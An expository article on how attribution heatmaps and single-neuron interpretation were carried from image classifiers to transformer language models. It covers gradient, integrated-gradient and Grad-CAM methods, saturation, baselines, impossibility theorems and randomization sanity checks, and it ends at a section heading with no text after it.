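# How attribution heatmaps and the single-neuron view were carried from image networks to transformers

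## The two assumptions and where they came from

Interpretability researchers try to explain what neural networks do and how they do it. Two of their practices come from work on image recognition in the early 2010s. One is the attribution heatmap, or saliency map, which uses colour to show a score for each part of an input. The score is meant to show how much that part contributed to the network's output. The other practice is to treat each neuron, a single hidden unit of the network, as a detector of one concept, such as a curve or a dog's head. Both appear in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus displayed the inputs that excite individual filters of an image network and covered patches of a picture to find out which ones mattered for the classification. Researchers later applied both practices to the transformer, the architecture behind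 today's language models.

### The parts of the two networks

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each number that comes out is an activation, which measures how strongly one neuron fires on the current input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

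An image network (a convolutional neural network trained on images) takes in pixels and outputs a score for each class. Each layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the resulting activations as a cube, in which two axes give the position in the picture and the third gives the channel, meaning the filter that produced the activation. A filter in a later layer takes a small window of the previous layer's cube as input, so activations in later layers depend on a wider patch of the picture than those in earlier layers.

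The word "neuron" is used slightly loosely here. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron at one position from the whole channel, but many researchers count the channel as one neuron because the same filter runs at every position. That seems to be how the online journal Distill counted around 10,000 unique neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of this work.

A transformer language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based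 Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after block $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention layer adds, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

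The neurons of a transformer are in the middle of its MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the residual stream. Because the function acts on each number separately, the architecture treats the axes that correspond to individual neurons differently from other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating it along with all the matrices that read from or write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. An individual neuron might therefore mean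 something in particular, but there is no reason to expect this of an individual number in the residual stream.

The last tool is the gradient, a list of derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative measures how fast a chosen output would change if that input number changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass, so gradients take very little compute.

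### Why both habits came easily to image researchers

A heatmap of a picture is itself a picture, so anyone can lay it over the original and see whether the bright region falls on the object being classified. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built their saliency maps from the gradient of a class score, which picks out the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object.

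The habit of reading single neurons had a longer history. Neuroscientists had recorded from single brain cells for decades and found that some responded very selectively. *The life of the cortical column* retells how, in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent several hours on one cell in a cat's visual cortex when they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes three lines of evidence that made it plausible that a single cell could encode something complex: cells responded selectively, specialised cells clustered in particular regions, and signals converged from stage to stage, so that later cells were more specialised than earlier ones. If one cell codes for an edge and a later one for a shape, it seems plausible that another could code for a table or a particular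 person.

The hypothetical endpoint got its name from a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, in which Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional surgeon who removed the cells for a patient's mother and then moved on to "grandmother cells". Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such cells exist, but admitted that they had no good alternative. Much later, recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes revealed a neuron that resembled one, firing at different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron stayed silent when she stood next to Brad Pitt and also fired at her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

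An image network has layers, and its small windows widen from stage to stage. This resembles the account of the visual system above closely enough to invite the same interpretation. Distill calls it the "original narrative of deep learning", in which each neuron combines the features of the previous layer into something more abstract and more meaningful. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, also took several of its tests from visual neuroscience, including showing a unit artificial curves and recording how its response varied with their angle. Neuroscientists had meanwhile become warier of single-neuron explanations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that both fields have found the activity of individual neurons often insufficient for understanding how a system computes.

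### The heatmap assumption

People who draw heatmaps seldom spell out what has to be true for the picture to mean what it appears to mean. It comes to three premises:

- **H1:** One can divide an output among the parts of the input.
- **H2:** The resulting map reflects what this trained model computes.
- **H3:** A position inside the network still stands for the same place in the input.

H1 holds exactly for a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, each pixel's share is its value times its weight, and the shares (plus a constant) add up to the score. Simonyan and colleagues start from this case and treat a deep network as approximately linear near a given image. But a deep network also responds to combinations of inputs. In "not bad", the mild praise comes from the two words together, and it is not obvious how much of it to credit to "not". H1 assumes that a sensible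 division exists even in such cases.

The word "this" in H2 matters because a map that traced the outlines of objects, or highlighted every emotional word, would look convincing whatever the network had learned. To explain the network, the map has to depend on the weights that training produced. Authors tend to take this dependence for granted. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, defines the saliency of a token as its relevance to the model's prediction, then states that users can easily understand why models make their decisions by examining the most salient parts.

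H3 matters only for heatmaps that depend on interpreting positions in a hidden layer. A method that takes the gradient all the way back to the pixels does not need it, but a method like Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM computes its scores on the coarse grid of a late layer and then stretches that grid over the picture, which makes sense only if the top left corner of the grid still represents the top left corner of the picture. Convolution gives some reason to think so, since each filter reads only a window around its own position. In a transformer, the vector at the position of the word "movie" starts out as the vector for "movie", and then attention adds information from other positions in each block. Someone who interprets that vector in a late block as information about "movie" is relying on H3.

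Simonyan and colleagues applied the assumption to images when they used their saliency maps to locate objects. They trained a network on 1.2 million pictures with class labels but no information about where the objects were. For a new picture, they computed the saliency map of the predicted class, took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as a sample of the background, and used a colour-segmentation program to extend the two regions. They then drew a box around the object region as their guess at the object's location. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method had an error of 46.4 per cent, counting a picture as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winning system, which had learned from location data, had an error of 29.9 per cent. The result was respectable for a network trained without location data, but it measures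 only whether bright pixels fall on objects, not whether the network relied on those pixels in the way the map suggests.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to sentences in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, crediting the work on vision and noting that the basic unit in language is the word and its vector, rather than the pixel, as in vision. Their models were recurrent networks, predecessors of the transformer that read a sentence one word after another, and the task was to judge whether the sentence was positive or negative. On "I hate the movie", all three of their models gave high saliency to "hate", and the model that read the sentence in both directions gave almost none to the other words. The highlighted word was the one a reader would expect, as when a heatmap highlights the dog in an image.

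*Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) later went further into the network. It examined models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. These models compare their hidden states for the words of the first sentence with those for the words of the second, and the study computed how strongly the decision depended on each comparison. In one example, the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap" stood out as a main reason the model judged the sentences contradictory. That reading depends on H3 as well as H1 and H2, because it treats the hidden states as the words themselves, although each state already carries information from elsewhere in its sentence.

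### The neuron assumption

The second habit also rests on three premises:

- **N1:** Each neuron stands for one concept.
- **N2:** The inputs that excite a neuron most reveal that concept.
- **N3:** The same concept describes what the neuron contributes to the output.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call a neuron "monosemantic" if it corresponds to a single concept. N1 is attractive because, as they observe, if all neurons were monosemantic, understanding a network would be as tractable as describing every neuron and its connections. For InceptionV1 that means about 10,000 descriptions, which Distill considered feasible for a group effort. Probably few researchers believed N1 held without exception, and it is best read as the strict version of a working rule. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of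 neurons, and add that this is often a single neuron.

N2 is the assumption that a neuron can be named from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and that the name also fits the rest of its range. Researchers can find these inputs by running a large collection through the network and keeping those that activate the neuron most. They can also start from a blank or random image and use the gradient to adjust it until the neuron activates strongly. This second method, called feature visualization, suits images better than text because it relies on small changes, which can be made to a pixel but not to a word. Both methods show only the top of the neuron's range.

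N3 is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it concerns the other side of the neuron. What an MLP layer adds to the residual stream is, apart from a constant, a sum over its neurons:

$$f = \sum_k m_k v_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, which depends on the input, and $v_k$ is a vector of weights fixed during training. A researcher can learn about $m_k$ from the inputs that excite the neuron, but the rest of the model receives $m_k v_k$, and $v_k$ need not be related to the concept that drives $m_k$. The same gap exists in image networks, where Olah and colleagues address it under the name "feature use". They examined which later units take input from the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and found units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

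Their dog-head detector shows how the premises work together on images. Feature visualization for this unit in InceptionV1 produced an image with impossible geometry but clearly doglike contents, and the photographs that activated the unit matched it. Olah and colleagues therefore called it a detector of dog heads in any pose. They then followed the weights backwards and described two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before joining in units that respond to both. Once every unit along the way has a name, the weights between them can be read as a small program for recognising dogs.

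Li and colleagues tried something similar with sentences, on a small scale. They plotted the 60 numbers their network used to represent a phrase as a row of coloured bars, and compared phrases that differed by a word or two. Adding "a lot" or "so much" strengthened a few particular bars. Negation reversed some others, less clearly but fairly consistently. They concluded that certain dimensions mark negation and quantification in a "surprisingly localist" manner, which is N1 stated in the vocabulary of neuroscience. Their evidence came from comparing inputs, similar to N2, but they chose the phrases themselves and did not search for the ones that activated a unit most strongly. Treating such a unit as the network's means of handling negation when it classifies a sentence adds N3.

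## What an attribution heatmap computes

Several calculations produce heatmaps that look alike. Each starts from premise H1, that one can divide an output among the parts of the input. This premise holds exactly for linear models, and the calculations extend it to nonlinear networks. Below, $f(x)$ is a single output number for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For a classifier, this is usually a logit, the raw score of one class before softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

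### Five ways to compute a map

The simplest score is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the size of its derivative:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and its score is the largest of their absolute values. The score therefore measures only how sensitive the output is to the pixel, so a pixel that counts against the class can look as bright on the map as one that counts for it.

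Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that the maps improved substantially when they multiplied the gradient by the input:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, a pixel's value multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel is exactly the pixel's share of the score. In a deep network, this product estimates how far the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly constant as the pixel's value goes to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. It reduces to the same product when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

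Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, drops the assumption of a constant slope. The user first chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance each input has travelled:

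$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so they are one way to divide up the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline. In practice a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of that difference.

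Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Striving for Simplicity* as a way to see what the higher layers of an image network respond to. The change concerns the ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $z$ was positive and otherwise passes on zero. Guided backpropagation requires $R$ to be positive as well:

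$$R_{\text{gradient}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0], \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

The extra condition discards the influence of neurons that lower the output, which makes the pictures much cleaner. However, the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and it is hard to say what it measures about the output. Roughly, it highlights pixels that connect to the output through active neurons whose influence is positive.

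Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. Let $A^k$ be the grid of activations of filter $k$ in that layer, and $Z$ the number of positions in the grid. The method averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per filter, adds up the grids with those weights, and keeps only the positive part:

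$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of scores. It marks where filters that tend to raise the class score are active. Some networks average each filter's activations over the whole picture and then take a weighted sum. In these networks, the class score is, up to a constant, proportional to the sum of the map's values before the final ReLU, so H1 holds exactly. But the shares belong to positions in a hidden layer, so the map still relies on H3.

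Selvaraju and colleagues compared the methods on a picture of a cat and a dog. The guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted a different animal for each. Grad-CAM's top-1 localization error was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 for the plain gradient on the same network. As with Simonyan's contest entry, that figure measures whether the bright region falls on the object. The near-identical maps are more worrying because a map that barely depends on the class might not depend much on the trained weights either. Randomization tests later examined this possibility.

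### Saturation and the choice of baseline

A function of two inputs is enough to separate the methods. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

and suppose that both inputs equal 1. One can think of them as two pieces of evidence, either of which is sufficient for the full score. Their sum is 2, well past the cap, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both, and so is gradient times input. This is saturation: the output depends on the inputs, but it has gone flat at the point where the method takes its derivative. Covering up one input at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did with patches of a picture, fails as well, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network of this kind to illustrate the problem in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

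Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives a different result. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. The slope for each input is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so

$$s_1 = s_2 = (1 - 0) \int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The two shares add up to 1, which is how far the output rose. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first input does not change along the path, so its share is 0. The second rises from 0 to 1, but the sum is at the cap from the start, so its share is also 0. This is correct too, since the output was already 1 at the baseline and there is no difference to divide. From the baseline (−1, 0), the shares are 4/3 and 2/3, although the function treats its inputs alike and both end at the same value.

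| Method at (1, 1) | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change with a tiny change in this input? |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | How much would the output fall at zero, if the slope stayed the same? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How should the rise from 0 to 1 be shared? |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | How should a rise of zero be shared? |
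| Integrated gradients from (−1, 0) | 4/3 | 2/3 | How should the rise from −1 to 1 be shared? |

Guided backpropagation has no row because its scores depend on how the network is built. If the network computes the function as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, both scores are 0. If it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which has the same value whenever the sum is not negative, the backward pass discards the second term and both scores are 1. Guided backpropagation therefore lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the property that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

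Gradient methods also missed an important pattern in a test on DNA sequences. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences that contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. They had generated the data themselves, so they knew that both patterns mattered. Gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, gave both patterns large scores.

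Methods that avoid saturation in this way need someone to choose a reference input, or baseline. In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues call this choice critical and suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used an empty background for handwritten digits, and for DNA either the average frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the same sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, but add that an image of pure noise would also contain no object. The choice affects the map because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a black dog score zero however much they affect the network's output.

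Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one way to divide the output among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over both orders. It gives each input one half. This method comes from the theory of cost sharing in economics, where its results are called Shapley values. Both divisions add up to the right total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

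They nevertheless argued for integrated gradients, claiming that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that follows a straight line treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this and gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. Anyone who accepts one of these sets has a reason to use the method, but the proofs cannot show that there is only one correct way to divide a network's output among its inputs.

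### From pixels to tokens

Researchers applied the plain gradient to text within months. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) adapted Simonyan's technique to score the words and sentences of a document, and used the sentence scores to choose sentences for a summary. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) used the technique to extract the sentences that express an opinion from film reviews. The researchers tested the extracts by comparing a separate reference classifier's performance on them with its performance on whole reviews. The extracts preserved more of the relevant information than those of several simpler methods. This makes the technique useful for summarising, but does not establish that the first network relied on the same sentences.

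In 2015, Li and colleagues found a case in which the method failed. They gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and the saliency map highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have used the first clause, despite that clause's low saliency scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

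Text also raises a problem that hardly arises with pixels, because a token's vector, called its embedding, has many entries, and the gradient has one number for each. Li and colleagues' heatmaps for these sentences had a row for each word, with a cell for each of 60 dimensions. Colouring a word with a single shade requires reducing its gradient to one number. Write $e$ for a token's embedding and $g$ for the gradient of the output with respect to it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists the usual options: the mean of the entries of $g$, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), or the dot product $g \cdot e$, which is the text version of gradient times input.

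The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output could change if one moved the embedding slightly in any direction. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding considers only the direction towards or away from zero, and estimates how much the output would fall if one removed the embedding. Suppose that the embedding is $e = (2, 1)$ and the gradient is $g = (1, -2)$. The L2 norm of $g$ is about 2.2, so the token is quite important by that measure. The dot product is $2 - 2 = 0$, so the token contributes nothing by the other measure. These results are compatible because the output is sensitive to which vector is in this position, but shrinking the current vector slightly would make no difference.

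The scores also differ in whether they can have a sign. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the gradient score exists only as an absolute quantity, whereas gradient times input and integrated gradients can be signed. A norm therefore cannot distinguish a word that supports a positive verdict from one that opposes it. The name "gradient × input" does not always refer to a signed score. *GlobEnc* (2022) uses it for a method that multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and takes the L2 norm of the result, which has no sign and is about 2.8 in the example above. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) still uses the L2 norm of the plain gradient, computing it for each token as part of a defence against hidden triggers in pre-trained language models.

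Integrated gradients needs a baseline for text too, and the usual one replaces each embedding with a vector of zeros, which no word has. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. They applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The method gave high scores to "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as expected, but it also showed that the network treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The heatmap is useful here because it suggests a specific fault that anyone can check by changing the name.

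### Dividing a logit or a probability

For a classifier, $f$ can be at least two things, the logit of a class or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. They also used it to generate pictures that maximise a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) noted that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet measured how much the choice affects heatmaps of text.

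Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had shown in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that in principle it can matter without limit. Softmax computes the probability of class $i$ from the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ as

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every picture can have completely different gradient maps. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. If $g$ is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the map for every class will have a bright spot in that corner, although the pixel's effect on the probabilities is unchanged.

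The argument applies to classifiers that end in a softmax and to maps computed from a single logit, which include Grad-CAM and the usual form of the plain gradient. It shows that such a function $g$ could exist, but not that ordinary training produces a troublesome one. It does not apply to maps computed from probabilities, such as integrated gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues define them, for outputs between 0 and 1.

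Probabilities also have a drawback. When a network is very confident, small changes to the input barely affect its probabilities or the loss, which training minimises. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate the loss gradient. They also show that adding a tiny, very rapid oscillation to the loss would drastically change its gradient while barely changing its value.

A better repair is to divide the difference between two logits, $f_i - f_j$, among the inputs, because any shared $g$ cancels. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes Yin and Neubig's "contrastive" versions of the gradient norm and of gradient times input, which do this for language models. The question becomes, for example, why the model predicted "has" rather than "have". Shrikumar and colleagues used a related remedy in 2016, subtracting the average weight across all classes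 from each class's final weights, which compares each class with the average class. In this form, H1 survives the logit-shift argument, provided that whoever draws the map states the comparison.

This leaves open why ordinary logit gradients look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of a trained classifier also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. A logit's gradient would then point towards pictures more typical of the class, whether or not the change helps to tell that class from others. To test this, they trained image networks with an extra loss term that made this implicit model fit real pictures better or worse. They then replaced the lowest-scoring pixels in each map with the average pixel value and measured the remaining accuracy. Networks with a better implicit model had better maps by this measure.

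In a second test, they used the maps of all the networks to choose which pixels to delete for one ordinary network. Maps from the networks with better implicit models worked better than the ordinary network's own. This is some evidence against H2, since a map that reflects what a network computes should work best for that network. It is not conclusive, because any map that reliably finds the background will be good at identifying pixels that do not matter.

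### What a share implies about behaviour

People usually want to learn from a heatmap how the model's output would change if part of the input were different. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist wants to know whether the network is responding to a watermark on the X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods is not guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

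They treat the matter as a statistical test. The user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature varies within a small window around its present value, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the rate at which the user correctly accepts the first description, and sensitivity the rate at which the user correctly rejects it, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses can always reach a specificity of one minus the sensitivity. The main theorem states that no rule based on the attribution can do better:

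$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The result has four conditions:

- The method must be complete, and it must be linear in the sense that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both requirements, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.
- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the window.
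- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, with no further knowledge of the data or the training.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily between them. The second's climbs to 2 halfway along and is falling when it reaches 1 at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases because the output differs by 1 between baseline and input, yet slightly increasing the feature from there raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Similarly, in the capped sum from earlier, integrated gradients gave each input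 a share of 0.5 at a point where no small change to either input affected the output. The plain gradient of zero correctly described the effect of small changes there.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examine whether attributions mislead outside the worst case, first with a calculation and then with an experiment. The calculation covers a simple family of one-variable models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true slope between a quarter and half of the time. The experiment used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and ran them on altered copies of test examples to measure how the output responded to a feature. They then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the response and identified the features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

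SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, ten at a time, whereas people read heatmaps by region, so the image results are weaker evidence against ordinary use than they seem. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

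Much is still possible under the theorem. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably separates features that matter from those that do not. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can vary, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output from a 5 per cent change in the features more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Integrated gradients still guarantees that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. H1 is therefore defensible as a rule of accounting once someone has fixed the output, the baseline and the method of division, but altering a part with a large share would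 not necessarily change the result.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that holds even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign scores to groups of features. Such a method could give the phrase "not bad" a single score, without dividing it between the two words. The usual heatmap can't display that score because it has one colour per pixel or word.

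## Whether a heatmap depends on the trained model

Premise H2, that a heatmap reflects what this trained model computes, is hard to test in full because nobody knows what the correct map for a deep network looks like. It is easier to test a weaker requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two randomization tests on this idea and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one. One of their experiments contained a bug, and critics have disputed how to interpret several others.

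### Two ways to erase what a network has learned

The first test randomizes the weights. The researcher computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same picture and class. The researcher then works down the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized each layer on its own, keeping the others intact, to see which layers each kind of map depends on.

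In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a new network of the same design until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance. If its heatmaps still match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot explain how the pictures relate to their labels.

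For the weight tests, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (little pictures of clothing). To compare two maps, they scaled both to lie between −1 and 1 and used four measures of similarity:

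- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which compares the order of the pixels from faintest to brightest;
- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which also distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it;
- SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images are, computed patch by patch;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

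As a calibration, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, also changed substantially in the label test. Grad-CAM passed too, since its maps changed when the weights did and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. However, its SSIM scores for Inception v3 stayed about as high as those of the methods that failed, so SSIM cannot be the basis for concluding that Grad-CAM passed.

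Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in either, however many layers they randomized. In a medical example, they used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network. In the label test the maps changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

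Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or any training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A reader who mistakes the outlined object in a saliency map for the reason behind the classification could make the same mistake with the edge detector's output.

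They also showed how edges can get into a map without any learning. Suppose a network applies a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

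so it depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere and the map is flat. The pattern changes at an edge, and an outline appears, even if $w$ is random.

### The bug in the guided backpropagation experiments

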